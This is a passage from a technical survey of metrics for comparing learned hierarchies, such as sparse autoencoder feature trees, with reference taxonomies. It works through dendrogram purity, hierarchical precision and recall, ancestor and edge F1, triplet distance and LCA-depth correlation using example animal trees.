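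Some definitions also pair each leaf with itself. Such a pair always scores 1, because a single leaf is a pure subtree. Naumov, Yaroslavtsev and Avdiukhin (2021), in *Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors*, divide by the sum of the squared class sizes, which is the correct total only if self-pairs are counted. *Rethinking Divisive Hierarchical Clustering from a Distributional Perspective* (2026) explicitly requires two different points. In a class of $n$ leaves, self-pairs make up $1/n$ of the total, so they matter most for small classes. At the lower cut, including them raises the shallow tree's score from 0.50 to 0.75 and the misplaced-leaf tree's score from 0.73 to 0.86.

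Large trees have too many pairs to list, so evaluations often sample them. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, estimate purity from 10,000 pairs on a graph of about a million addresses. The sampling error is at most 0.005, which is small enough for most comparisons. But they first divided the graph into communities and drew both members of each pair from the same community. This is fair to the models they compare, which all share that division, but the scores don't reflect cases where the division separated addresses that belong together. Sampling only within branches of a feature tree would likewise miss errors near the root, such as a dog feature placed among bird features.

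### Features or inputs as leaves

Dendrogram purity is usually computed on trees whose leaves are data points, such as photographs or newsgroup posts. The leaves of a feature tree are features, and the measure can be adapted to them in two ways.

The calculations above use the simpler method, which treats each bottom feature as a leaf and takes its class from the taxonomy node it matches. Each feature then counts once, however often it is active.

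The alternative is to attach the inputs themselves to the tree, each under its most specific active feature. A photograph of a dog goes under *dog* if that feature is active, and otherwise under the deepest feature that is. The classes then come from the photographs' labels, so no node matching is needed. But an input usually activates dozens of features in several branches, so a rule has to pick one, such as the strongest. Common animals also get more weight than rare ones.

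With 100 photographs of each animal, all routed correctly, the scores are:

| Cut | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Four small groups | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Eight animals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The first two rows are close to the values with self-pairs, because two photographs of the same animal usually meet at that animal's own feature. The third row can be computed only with inputs, since a class with a single feature has no pairs. It is also the only row where the incomplete tree loses any purity. Its horse photographs stop at *hoofed animal*, where half the photographs show cows, and its robin photographs stop at *songbird*, which also holds sparrows. So each of the three trees scores lowest at one of the three cuts.

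When some inputs stop at an internal feature instead of reaching a leaf, the tree is what *Hierarchy of Groups Evaluation Using Different F-score Variants* (2016) calls a hierarchy of clusters. The paper warns that the classic measures, which score clusters one by one, cannot detect that a cluster has moved to a different place in the tree. Dendrogram purity can detect such a move, but only if it changes which classes share a subtree.

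### Missing leaves, stray features and partial matches

When features are the leaves, dendrogram purity does not penalize missing features. The incomplete tree has no *horse* or *robin*, so the average excludes every pair that includes them. At the lower cut, its perfect score is based on only two pairs, dog with cat and eagle with hawk, because the cow and the sparrow have no partners left. Counting each missing pair as 0 would give the tree a score of 0.50 at both cuts, but that may be too harsh, since two missing leaves out of eight remove half of the pairs. Reporting the number of remaining pairs alongside the purity is a better solution.

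Unmatched features left at the bottom of the tree can lower the score. One meaningless leaf under *mammal* in the shallow tree would reduce the share for every mammal pair to 4/5 and lower the purity at the upper cut from 1.00 to 0.90. Dropping the leaf restores the perfect score, so the pruning rule is part of the metric, as it is with tree edit distance.

Purity gives partial credit to clusters that are nearly right. In the misplaced-leaf tree, the *raptor* cluster contains an extra dog but still scores 2/3 for the eagle and hawk pair, whereas the ordinary Robinson–Foulds distance would count the cluster as wrong. Imperfect internal features affect purity only through the links they produce in the tree. If absorption stops the mammal feature from activating on dogs, a tree built from co-activations might attach *dog* directly to *animal*. If the rest of the tree were correct, purity at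 the upper cut would then be 0.875.

A tree with a serious error near the root can still score high. Suppose a tree splits dogs and cats from everything else, and only then separates hoofed animals from birds. No choice of branches in this tree reproduces the division into mammals and birds, yet its purity is 0.83, or 7/8 if self-pairs are counted. Kobren and colleagues use a similar arrangement to show how a simple clustering algorithm can fail, and also derive a bound of 7/8. Even a random tree scores above 0, because a pair that meets only at the root still receives a score equal to its class's share of all the leaves.

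### What a perfect score can hide

Naumov and colleagues object that purity reveals little about the tree as a whole. A tree gets a perfect score if each class has its own subtree, whatever the arrangement above or inside those subtrees. A tree that joined carnivores with songbirds and hoofed animals with raptors would score 1.00 at the cut into four small groups and 0.67 at the upper cut, so only the upper cut would show the mistake. But the upper cut would not show that a tree had wrongly paired dogs with horses and cats with cows.

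Heller and Ghahramani had run into the same limit in their original experiments. They clustered posts from four newsgroups (baseball, hockey, cars and space), and their algorithm grouped baseball and hockey under a general sports branch. They counted this as an advantage that purity scores do not fully capture. The reference contained only the four classes, so joining baseball to cars would have scored just as well.

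Naumov and colleagues prefer objectives that need no classes. The best known, by Dasgupta, multiplies the similarity of each pair of leaves by the size of the smallest subtree containing both, and sums the results. A low total means that similar leaves are grouped together in small subtrees. The objective uses the whole tree, but it measures the tree's agreement with the similarities, not with a taxonomy.

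Grandien and colleagues point out that the internal nodes of a dendrogram are only connection points, while those of a sparse autoencoder's feature hierarchy are features with their own meanings. Purity also fails to score these meanings because, like Robinson–Foulds distance, it uses an internal node only to determine which leaves lie below it.

The share of features that purity leaves unscored depends on the dictionary. Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from several autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model of images and text. Their counts of nodes and leaves imply that about 11% of the features in the top-k hierarchy have children, and so go unscored, compared with about 41% in the hierarchy with the most levels, which came from one type of Matryoshka autoencoder. Purity therefore leaves out the largest share of features in the hierarchies with the most structure to test. For their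 own comparison, they adapted cophenetic correlation, another clustering measure.

### Leaf purity and least hierarchical distance

When many inputs share a leaf, dendrogram purity may mostly reflect how well the leaves sort them. In *From Logits to Hierarchies*, Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) compared methods that arrange photographs in a tree whose leaves are clusters of images. They warn that dendrogram purity is highly correlated with leaf purity, which measures how unmixed the leaves are. If the leaves are nearly pure, most photographs of the same class are in the same leaf, and the scores for those pairs don't depend on the hierarchy above the leaves.

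Their results mostly support this. They ran their own method on three datasets with two underlying models, and the six resulting trees rank in the same order by leaf purity (0.70 to 0.995) as by dendrogram purity (0.50 to 0.99). But high leaf purity doesn't guarantee high dendrogram purity. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a competing method had a leaf purity of 0.56 but a dendrogram purity of only 0.011.

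The same would happen if inputs were routed to features. When the classes are the eight animals, the misplaced-leaf tree scores 1.00 because each animal has a clean feature, even though one of those features is in the wrong half of the tree.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore add a second measure, least hierarchical distance. It considers only the set $Q$ of pairs that have the same class but are in different leaves:

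$$LHD = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(i,j) \in Q} \frac{\log_2 t_{ij} - 1}{\log_2 K - 1},$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the number of links on the path between the two leaves and $K$ is the number of classes. Lower is better. Two leaves with the same parent are two links apart and score 0. In a binary tree with $K$ leaves, the longest possible path has $K$ links and scores 1.

This measure responds to the hierarchy, but it also gives shallow trees better scores. One method in the comparison collapsed to two or three leaves on CIFAR-100 and had the best distance, 0.121, against 0.235 for the best proper hierarchy. Palumbo and colleagues mark this result as an artifact.

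The example trees have the same difficulty without any collapse. Two classes would make the denominator zero, so let $K$ be 8, the number of leaves. At the cut into mammals and birds, the shallow tree has a distance of 0, because all four mammals share a parent, as do all four birds. The reference tree itself has a distance of 0.33, because a dog and a horse are four links apart in it. Dendrogram purity gives both trees 1.00 at that cut, because it counts only the leaves in each subtree, not the links between them. Least hierarchical distance is reasonable for comparing binary trees with equal numbers of leaves, but removing the middle levels of a feature tree with many children per node could improve its score.

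## Hierarchical precision and recall

Hierarchical precision and recall depend on the names of the nodes above each node, while Robinson–Foulds distance and dendrogram purity depend on the leaves below it. Swapping the *mammal* and *bird* features in an otherwise perfect tree would lower both hierarchical precision and recall to 0.40 but leave the Robinson–Foulds distance at 0.

### Scoring a single label

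These measures come from hierarchical classification, where a program assigns items to classes that form a hierarchy. In 2005, Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili, in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, needed to score a program that sorted articles about yeast genes into the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of gene functions. They extended each label with all the classes above it except the root, which every item belongs to anyway. If $T_i$ is the extended set for the true label of item $i$ and $P_i$ is the extended set for the predicted label, then

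$$hP = \frac{\sum_i |T_i \cap P_i|}{\sum_i |P_i|}, \qquad hR = \frac{\sum_i |T_i \cap P_i|}{\sum_i |T_i|}.$$

For a photograph of a dog, the true set in the reference tree is *mammal*, *carnivore* and *dog*. Five wrong or imprecise labels would score as follows:

| Predicted label | Extended set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | mammal, carnivore, cat | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *horse* | mammal, hoofed animal, horse | 1/3 | 1/3 |
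| *hawk* | bird, raptor, hawk | 0 | 0 |
| *carnivore* | mammal, carnivore | 1 | 2/3 |
| *mammal* | mammal | 1 | 1/3 |

Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted a measure that gives credit for partly correct labels, penalizes distant errors more than near ones, and penalizes errors near the root more than deeper ones. Counting the links between the predicted and true classes does not meet the third requirement. *Cat* and *dog* are two links apart, as are *bird* and *mammal*, but hierarchical precision and recall are both 2/3 when *cat* is confused with *dog* and 0 when *bird* is confused with *mammal*.

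The measure therefore favours programs that get the general classes right. In a test on 3,305 articles and 1,025 classes, a learning algorithm that ignored the hierarchy had a hierarchical F1 of 15%, while the same algorithm trained on the extended labels reached 59%. Kiritchenko and colleagues attribute the gain to better classification at the high levels, which the measure favours and which get far more training examples from the extended labels.

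According to *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023), hierarchical precision and recall appear often in recent studies, but the field has no consensus on which measure to use.

### From labels to whole trees

The same idea works for two trees if the items are ancestor pairs, each consisting of a node and any node above it other than the root. Let $A_L$ be the set of ancestor pairs in the learned tree and $A_R$ the set in the reference tree. Then

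$$P = \frac{|A_L \cap A_R|}{|A_L|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A_L \cap A_R|}{|A_R|}.$$

The reference tree has 20 ancestor pairs, two for each of the eight leaves and one for each of the four middle nodes. The simpler alternative compares only edges, the direct links between parent and child. The reference tree has 14 edges, including the two from the root.

| Tree | Ancestor P | Ancestor R | Ancestor F1 | Edge P | Edge R | Edge F1 |
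|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Incomplete | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Both versions rank the trees in the same order, with the first two almost tied, but they score the shallow tree very differently. The shallow tree places *dog* directly under *mammal*. This is a correct ancestor pair, because *mammal* is also above *dog* in the reference tree, but it is an incorrect edge, because the reference tree has *carnivore* in between. The same happens to all eight leaves, so only the two edges from the root to *mammal* and *bird* are correct. Skipping a level lowers only recall on ancestor pairs, but it lowers both precision and recall on edges.

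Counting the root as an ancestor would add one easy pair for every other node and raise the shallow tree's ancestor F1 from 0.57 to 0.69. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention for the root.

Ling, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BoostTaxo*, describe edge F1 as the stricter measure. That is true for skipped levels but not for nodes on the wrong branch, as some single changes to the reference tree show:

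| Change | Ancestor F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* moves under *hoofed animal* | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| *dog* moves under *raptor* | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| *carnivore* moves under *bird*, with *dog* and *cat* | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| *dog* and *eagle* trade places | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Edge F1 is the same for the first three changes because each breaks one link. Ancestor F1 falls more when nodes move farther or when more nodes move. Robinson–Foulds distance ranks the second and third changes in the opposite order from ancestor F1. Ancestor F1 seems the better guide here, since moving the branch puts two animals on the wrong side of the tree instead of one.

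### When the two versions disagree about real systems

Most evidence on how these measures behave comes from taxonomy induction, in which a program receives a list of concept names and arranges them in a tree. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARROW*, compared four systems on 1,000 concepts from Google's product taxonomy, all using the language model GPT-5:

| System | Edge F1 | Ancestor F1 |
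|---|---|---|
| LLMscorer | 0.588 | 0.453 |
| SPARROW | 0.579 | 0.745 |
| TaxoGPT | 0.566 | 0.619 |
| Chain-of-Layer | 0.383 | 0.386 |

LLMscorer ranks first on edges and third on ancestor pairs. It chooses a parent for each concept separately, which gives many correct links, but a wrong choice high in the tree gives every concept below it wrong ancestors. SPARROW builds small trees from groups of related concepts and then merges them. A group often lacks an intermediate concept, so its tree links a concept directly to a more distant ancestor, as the shallow tree does. SPARROW can insert the missing concept between the two during merging. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues switched off that step, edge F1 fell by only 0.02 but ancestor F1 fell by 0.24.

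Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (*Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*, 2026) found a smaller reversal on five taxonomies from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. With the same language model and five worked examples in the prompt, Chain-of-Layer beat their system TIGA on ancestor F1, 78.0% to 75.6%, but lost on edge F1, 50.2% to 55.3%. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.3 and 3.1 points, so this is weaker evidence than the reversal on Google's taxonomy.

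Researchers in this field also share reference taxonomies from TExEval, a taxonomy-extraction task run in 2015 and 2016 as part of SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. The version of TExEval-2 that Limniatis and colleagues use has 18 taxonomies with 94 concepts on average. The taxonomies average slightly more links than a tree of that size can have, so some concepts have several parents and no tree can score perfectly. On the TExEval-2 food taxonomy, TaxoGPT had a higher edge F1 than SPARROW (0.606 against 0.475), but SPARROW had the higher ancestor F1.

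This suggests reporting both ancestor precision and edge precision for feature trees. High ancestor precision with low edge precision points to missing levels. If edge precision is higher than ancestor precision, a link high in the tree is probably wrong.

### The weight of deep nodes

A node $d$ edges below the root contributes $d - 1$ ancestor pairs. In the reference tree, the leaves account for 16 of the 20 pairs, though only 8 of the 14 edges end at a leaf. Real taxonomies have uneven depths, so a branch with many ranks can dominate the score. A leaf ten edges down counts nine times as much as a leaf two edges down, even if both matter equally to the user.

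Kiritchenko and colleagues sum over all items before dividing, which preserves the unequal weighting of nodes. The documentation of HiClass, a current software package for hierarchical classification, gives the same formulas. Computing precision and recall separately for each node and then averaging would give every node equal weight.

In *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) object to adding all of a label's ancestors, because this over-penalizes errors at nodes with many ancestors. It can also inflate scores, since every extra level above two confused classes gives them one more ancestor in common. They mainly propose extending each label only as far as the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the deepest node above both labels. For the labels *dog* and *cat*, this gives the sets {dog, carnivore} and {cat, carnivore}. In the table, precision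 and recall are equal in every row, and the root counts as an ancestor, as it does in their worked examples.

| True and predicted label | All ancestors | Up to the LCA |
|---|---|---|
| *dog*, *cat* | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| *dog*, *horse* | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| *dog*, *hawk* | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *mammal*, *bird* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the taxonomy gained two more ranks between *animal* and *mammal*, the first score in the left column would rise from 3/4 to 5/6, while the first score in the right column would stay at 1/2. But stopping at the LCA also means that confusing *dog* with *cat* scores the same as confusing *mammal* with *bird*, which violates Kiritchenko and colleagues' third requirement. Kosmopoulos and colleagues themselves describe errors in the upper levels as more severe. Keeping all the ancestors is probably better for testing whether a dictionary gets the broad divisions right, but there is more reason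 to stop at the LCA when comparing results across taxonomies of different depths.

The LCA version also distinguishes some errors that the full ancestor sets score the same. Suppose a program gives an item its correct label plus one wrong label, and the item is four levels down, counting the root. Hierarchical F1 is 0.89 whether the wrong label is a sibling of the correct one or a child of its grandparent, because the correct label already includes all the wrong label's ancestors. The LCA version gives 0.80 for the sibling and 0.67 for the more distant error. This matters for sparse autoencoders because one input usually activates many features.

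A second remedy, multi-label graph induced accuracy, pairs each predicted class with the nearest true class and counts the links between them, up to a maximum. With a maximum of 5, calling a dog a cat scores 0.8 and calling it a horse scores 0.6. Kosmopoulos and colleagues generally prefer the LCA version, because counting links can count the same part of the tree several times. They also report that the choice of measure affected the rankings of real systems in two text-classification competitions.

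Both remedies compare labels within one taxonomy. One can apply them to a feature tree by treating each node's learned parent as the predicted label and its reference parent as the true label. For the shallow tree's *dog*, the predicted label is *mammal* and the true label is *carnivore*. The LCA version gives this prediction a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, whereas edge scoring would give it no credit.

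### Taxonomic overlap

Researchers who build ontologies, formal descriptions of a field's concepts and their relations, developed a related measure that already averages over concepts. Maedche and Staab (2002), in *Measuring Similarity between Ontologies*, define a concept's semantic cotopy as the set containing the concept and everything above and below it. The concept's taxonomic overlap is the size of the intersection of its cotopies in the two trees divided by the size of their union. The cotopy of *dog* is *dog*, *raptor*, *bird* and *animal* in the misplaced-leaf tree, and *dog*, *carnivore*, *mammal* and *animal* in the reference tree. These sets share two of six concepts, so the overlap is 1/3.

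A missing concept lowers the overlap for every concept above and below it, even when the remaining concepts are in the right places. Dellschaft and Staab (2006), in *On How to Perform a Gold Standard Based Evaluation of Ontology Learning*, therefore use a common cotopy, which contains only concepts that occur in both hierarchies and leaves out the concept itself. They compute precision and recall for each concept, average each measure, and combine the two averages into a taxonomic F1. They also compute the harmonic mean of that F1 and the share of reference concepts that the learned hierarchy contains.

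| Tree | Overlap, averaged over shared concepts | F1 on common cotopies | Combined with share of concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Incomplete | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The trees rank differently in each column. The incomplete tree is best in the first, ties with the shallow tree in the second, and falls behind the misplaced-leaf tree in the third. The second column ignores missing concepts, as pruning does before a Robinson–Foulds comparison. Reporting that column and the share of concepts found separately avoids deciding how many missing concepts are as bad as one misplaced concept.

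### Soft matching

All the scores so far require a yes-or-no decision about whether two nodes match. This decision affects the scores most when the node is high in the tree. If every link in a learned tree were correct but its mammal feature narrowly missed the cut-off, all six pairs with *mammal* as the ancestor would count as wrong, and ancestor precision and recall would fall to 0.70.

The continuous F1 of Lo and colleagues avoids such jumps. It pairs links one-to-one and scores each pair by its less similar end. With labelled inputs, the rule could use each feature's F1 instead of the similarity between names. A mammal feature that misses dogs has an F1 of 0.86, so the six pairs would each score 0.86 and the tree would score 0.96.

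Soft matching also reduces the penalty for skipped levels. Suppose each middle node's name has a similarity of 0.5 to its parent's, and no other pair of names is more similar. The shallow tree's link from *mammal* to *dog* then scores 0.5 when paired with the reference link from *carnivore* to *dog*. The tree's edge F1 rises from 0.17 to 0.50.

Lo and colleagues add a graph F1, which compares nodes together with their surroundings. It combines the embedding of each node's name with those of nodes up to two links away, then pairs the nodes of the two hierarchies one-to-one. They tested these scores on hierarchies of Wikipedia categories that several methods produced. The figures below are for their system, OLLM, which fine-tunes a language model, and for a baseline that repeats the hierarchy from the training data.

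| Method | Literal F1 | Fuzzy F1 | Continuous F1 | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the training data | 0.134 | 0.837 | 0.314 | 0.419 |
| OLLM | 0.093 | 0.915 | 0.500 | 0.644 |

Of the eight methods, the baseline had the highest literal F1 and the lowest continuous F1. Lo and colleagues attribute this to the literal score, which counts only identical wording and so rewards copying wherever the training and test categories overlap. This is a convincing argument against scoring by exact names alone.

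Graph F1, however, can be high even when a hierarchy's links are wrong. In a second test, on arXiv's subject categories, a method that looks for phrases like "dogs such as chihuahuas" had a fuzzy F1 of 0.000, meaning that none of its links was close to a reference link. Its graph F1 was still 0.553, the second best of eight. Lo and colleagues had given this method the correct concept names in advance, which probably accounts for most of the score. Soft-cardinality measures are even less sensitive to wrong links. As Zhang and colleagues point out in TaxoBench, such a score can be perfect even when every subtree has been rewired.

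TaxoBench's Sem-Path is a soft score for chains of ancestors. For each paper, it aligns the categories above that paper in the two trees, keeping their order. Each aligned pair adds one minus the similarity of the names to a total $J$, and each category left over adds 1. The paper's score is $1/(1+J)$, and Sem-Path is the average over papers. If the eight animals took the place of papers and only identical names counted as similar, every animal in the shallow tree would have one category left over and score 0.50. The misplaced-leaf tree would average 0.92.

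Missing levels also lower scores substantially in practice. The two people who built taxonomies for ten of TaxoBench's surveys averaged 53.9% against the experts' trees, while the language models averaged 28.2%. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the models' shallower trees by collapsing the experts' trees to matching depths, the human lead shrank from about 26 points to 13. About half of the original gap therefore came from depth, and the rest came from differences in the categories or in where papers were placed.

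### When the taxonomy is incomplete

Precision counts anything absent from the reference as an error. Suppose a learned tree contains the whole reference tree plus features for corgis and greyhounds under *dog*. Each new feature adds three ancestor pairs, with *dog*, *carnivore* and *mammal*. All six pairs are true, but ancestor precision falls to 20/26 = 0.77 and F1 to 0.87, below the F1 of 0.90 for the tree that places *dog* under *raptor*. Edge precision falls less, to 14/16 = 0.88, because each new feature adds only one edge.

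Extra middle nodes cause the same problem. If the shallow tree were the reference and a dictionary had learned the full 15-node tree, recall on ancestor pairs would be perfect and precision would be 0.40. The feature for all reptiles, which has no counterpart in the GBIF backbone, would lower precision through its ancestor pair with each reptile group below it.

Some extra nodes deserve a penalty. A meaningless feature between *animal* and its two children would add 14 false pairs and lower ancestor precision to 20/34 = 0.59. A correct feature that the taxonomy lacks would lower precision by the same amount in the same position.

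In large dictionaries, unrelated features dominate precision, just as they dominate tree edit distance. Even if Peng and colleagues' 114,762 extracted links included the correct parent for all 499 species categories, edge precision would be at most 0.4%. The practical solution is to compute precision only over pairs in which both nodes have a counterpart in the taxonomy, and to report the number of unmatched features separately. This avoids penalizing valid features that the taxonomy lacks, such as corgis, but it also leaves meaningless features unpenalized.

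The TExEval organizers also had people directly assess samples of the extra links, those missing from the reference. In *RaTE*, Gao and Langlais (2023) use a language model to judge links without a reference, because reference taxonomies may not cover the subject and matching concepts to them is hard. They give the model sentences such as "mussel is a type of …" and accept a link if the parent is among the ten most likely completions. The score is the share of links accepted. On seven taxonomies built from restaurant reviews, the score correlated well with human judgments, and it fell as they added errors to a taxonomy.

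Gao and Langlais' method would suit the corgi and greyhound features, but it measures only precision. It would accept the shallow tree's link from *mammal* to *dog* without penalizing the missing *carnivore*. The model's errors also affect the score. The model's most likely completion for *mussel* was "fish", so the method would accept a tree that placed mussels under fish. With a feature tree, errors in the features' written labels would also affect the score.

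## Lowest-common-ancestor agreement

In the reference tree, *dog* and *cat* meet at *carnivore*, *dog* and *horse* meet one step higher at *mammal*, and *dog* and *hawk* meet only at the root. These meeting points are called lowest common ancestors (LCAs), and the deeper the LCA, the more closely the two concepts are related. Triplet agreement and correlation of LCA depths are among the ways to measure whether two trees agree on these relationships. Both require matching only the leaves of the two trees, as Robinson–Foulds distance does.

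### Rooted triplets

The simplest check is to take three leaves and find which two join first. In the reference tree, dog and cat join before either joins horse. Any of the three pairs can join first, or all three leaves can meet at the same node, in which case the triplet is unresolved. The reference tree's eight leaves form 56 triplets, all of which are resolved because each internal node has two children.

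The shallow tree leaves a triplet unresolved only when all three animals are mammals or all three are birds. There are four triplets of each kind. In the other 48, the two animals from the same group correctly join first.

In the misplaced-leaf tree, the 35 triplets without the dog are all correct. The 21 with the dog divide as follows:

- With two other mammals (3 triplets), one is correct and two are wrong. For example, cat and horse now join before either joins the dog.
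- With one mammal and one bird (12 triplets), the dog always joins the bird first, so all 12 are wrong.
- With two birds (6 triplets), sparrow and robin still join first, which is correct. Eagle, hawk and dog are undecided, and the other four triplets are wrong.

| Tree | Agree | Undecided | Contradicted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 48 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 37 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
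| Incomplete | 20 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The incomplete tree has six leaves, which form only 20 triplets. Losing a quarter of the leaves therefore removes almost two thirds of the triplets. The ranking depends on how the score treats the two middle categories and the missing triplets:

| Share of triplets that agree | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of those the tree decides | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
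| Out of those the tree can form | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Out of all 56 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Bansal, Dong and Fernández-Baca (2009), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees*, turn the choice about undecided triplets into a number. Their distance between two trees is

$$d^{(p)} = |D| + p\,(|R_1| + |R_2|),$$

where $D$ is the set of triplets that the trees decide differently, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets that only the first or only the second tree decides, and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. In biology, a node with many children can mean that several lineages really split at once, or that the data were too weak to show the order. A $p$ of 1 suits the first reading and a $p$ of 0 suits the second. A feature tree has the same ambiguity. If *mammal* has four direct children, the model may have no concept in between, or the dictionary may have failed to learn it.

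The shallow tree's distance is $8p$ and the misplaced-leaf tree's is $18 + p$, so the shallow tree is closer to the reference at every $p$. Tree edit distance gave the opposite order. If each missing triplet also adds $p$, the incomplete tree's distance is $36p$. It then ties with the shallow tree as the closest at $p = 0$ and becomes the farthest once $p$ exceeds 18/35, or about 0.51.

Setting $p$ to 2/3 is a reasonable choice. A random guess at an undecided triplet would be wrong two times out of three, so leaving the triplet undecided gives the same penalty, on average, as guessing. Values below 1/2 also break the triangle inequality, because two trees that contradict each other on a triplet are 1 apart, but the total distance through a tree that leaves it undecided is only $2p$.

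### What triplets weight

Triplets mostly test the broadest division. Of the 56 triplets here, 48 include both mammals and birds, so a tree that gets only that split right scores 0.86. In a large tree whose root divides the leaves in half, about three quarters of the triplets include leaves from both halves. A dictionary with good general features and no middle levels will therefore score well.

A single misplaced leaf affects triplet agreement less than it affects Robinson–Foulds distance. Bansal and colleagues note that two trees can share many triplets without sharing a single cluster. For example, moving one leaf in the ten-leaf example from Böcker and colleagues produced the maximum Robinson–Foulds distance, but the two trees still agree on all 84 triplets that exclude the moved leaf, out of 120 in total.

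Triplet counts and Robinson–Foulds distance also disagree about moved branches. If *carnivore* moves under *bird* with both dog and cat, the tree contradicts 16 triplets and leaves 8 undecided, compared with 14 and 4 if only the dog moves. But the Robinson–Foulds distance, where lower is better, is 3 for the larger move and 5 for the smaller one. Pompei and colleagues describe this difference for two subtrees that trade places, where Robinson–Foulds distance depends on how far apart the subtrees are and quartet distance depends on how large they are.

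Quartet distance is the equivalent of triplet distance for unrooted trees. It compares how two trees split each set of four leaves into two pairs. A rooted triplet is the same as a quartet whose fourth member is a dummy leaf at the root. Feature trees have roots, so triplets are the natural choice.

Pompei and colleagues also made a quartet version of their score for coarse reference trees. It divides the number of contradicted quartets by the number that the reference resolves. With the best tree-building method, the average score ranged from 7% for Pacific language families to 17% for Eurasian ones. The triplet equivalent would be 0 for the shallow tree, which contradicts no reference triplets, and 18/56 = 0.32 for the misplaced-leaf tree.

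Listing every triplet is slow for large trees, since a tree with 1,000 leaves has about 166 million of them. Faster algorithms avoid the list. According to *Computing Quartet Distance is Equivalent to Counting 4-Cycles* (2018), computing triplet distance takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for trees of any shape with $n$ leaves. The time bound for quartets also grows with the largest number of links at any node, which is a drawback for feature trees, where one parent may have dozens of children. *Cache Oblivious Algorithms for Computing the Triplet Distance Between Trees* (2017) extends the triplet calculation to trees too large for main memory.

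### Correlation of LCA depths

Triplets record which pair joins first but not how much earlier. Cophenetic correlation also uses the levels at which pairs meet. In its original form, it compares a dendrogram with the dissimilarities from which an algorithm built it. To compare two trees, take every pair of leaves, find the depth of its LCA in each tree, and correlate the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

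Here $x$ is the depth in the reference tree, $y$ is the depth in the learned tree, and the sums run over all pairs of leaves. The root has depth 0. For the shallow tree, the 28 pairs fall into three groups:

| Pairs | Number | Depth in reference | Depth in shallow tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same middle node, such as dog and cat | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Same side, different middle nodes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A mammal and a bird | 16 | 0 | 0 |

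The depths sum to 16 in the reference tree and 12 in the shallow tree. The products of the two depths sum to 16, so the numerator of the correlation is 16 − (16 × 12)/28 = 9.14. The squared depths sum to 24 and 12, so the two terms under the square root are 24 − 16²/28 = 14.86 and 12 − 12²/28 = 6.86. The correlation is 9.14/√(14.86 × 6.86) = 0.91.

The misplaced-leaf tree has a correlation of only 0.49 because its one wrong link changes the LCA depth of all seven pairs that include the dog. For instance, dog and cat drop from depth 2 to 0, while dog and eagle rise from 0 to 2. The incomplete tree scores 1.00 on the 15 pairs it can form. Giving each missing pair a depth of 0, as though the two animals met at the root, would lower its correlation to 0.62, between those of the other two trees.

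A meaningless feature between the root and everything else would add 1 to every LCA depth and leave the correlation unchanged. Uneven changes in depth do affect it. In an otherwise perfect tree, a chain of five extra nodes between *animal* and *mammal* lowers the correlation to 0.73, because the LCAs of all mammal pairs are now much deeper than those of bird pairs. Correlating the ranks of the depths instead limits the drop, giving 0.95. The chain does not affect Robinson–Foulds distance or triplet agreement.

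### Wu–Palmer similarity

A related measure adjusts for the depth of the two concepts as well as the depth of their LCA. In 1994, Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, needed it for translating English verbs into Chinese. Chinese has no general verb for *break*, so their program looked for the nearest available concept in a hierarchy. For concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$, they define

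$$\mathrm{sim}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_3},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the distances from the two concepts up to their LCA, and $N_3$ is the distance from the LCA to the root.

With distances counted in links, the similarity in the reference tree is 4/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.67 for dog and cat, 0.33 for dog and horse, and 0 for dog and hawk. These values equal the hierarchical F1 scores for mistaking one animal for the other, because the two concepts' extended sets have $N_1 + N_3$ and $N_2 + N_3$ members and share $N_3$ of them. Counting the root as a level raises all three values, as it does for hierarchical F1.

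Two trees can be compared by taking the difference between each pair of leaves' similarity in one tree and in the other, then averaging over all pairs. In the shallow tree, any two mammals or any two birds have a similarity of 0.50. Twelve pairs are therefore off by 0.17 each, which gives an average difference of 0.07 over all pairs. The average for the misplaced-leaf tree is 0.12.

### Unequal steps in WordNet

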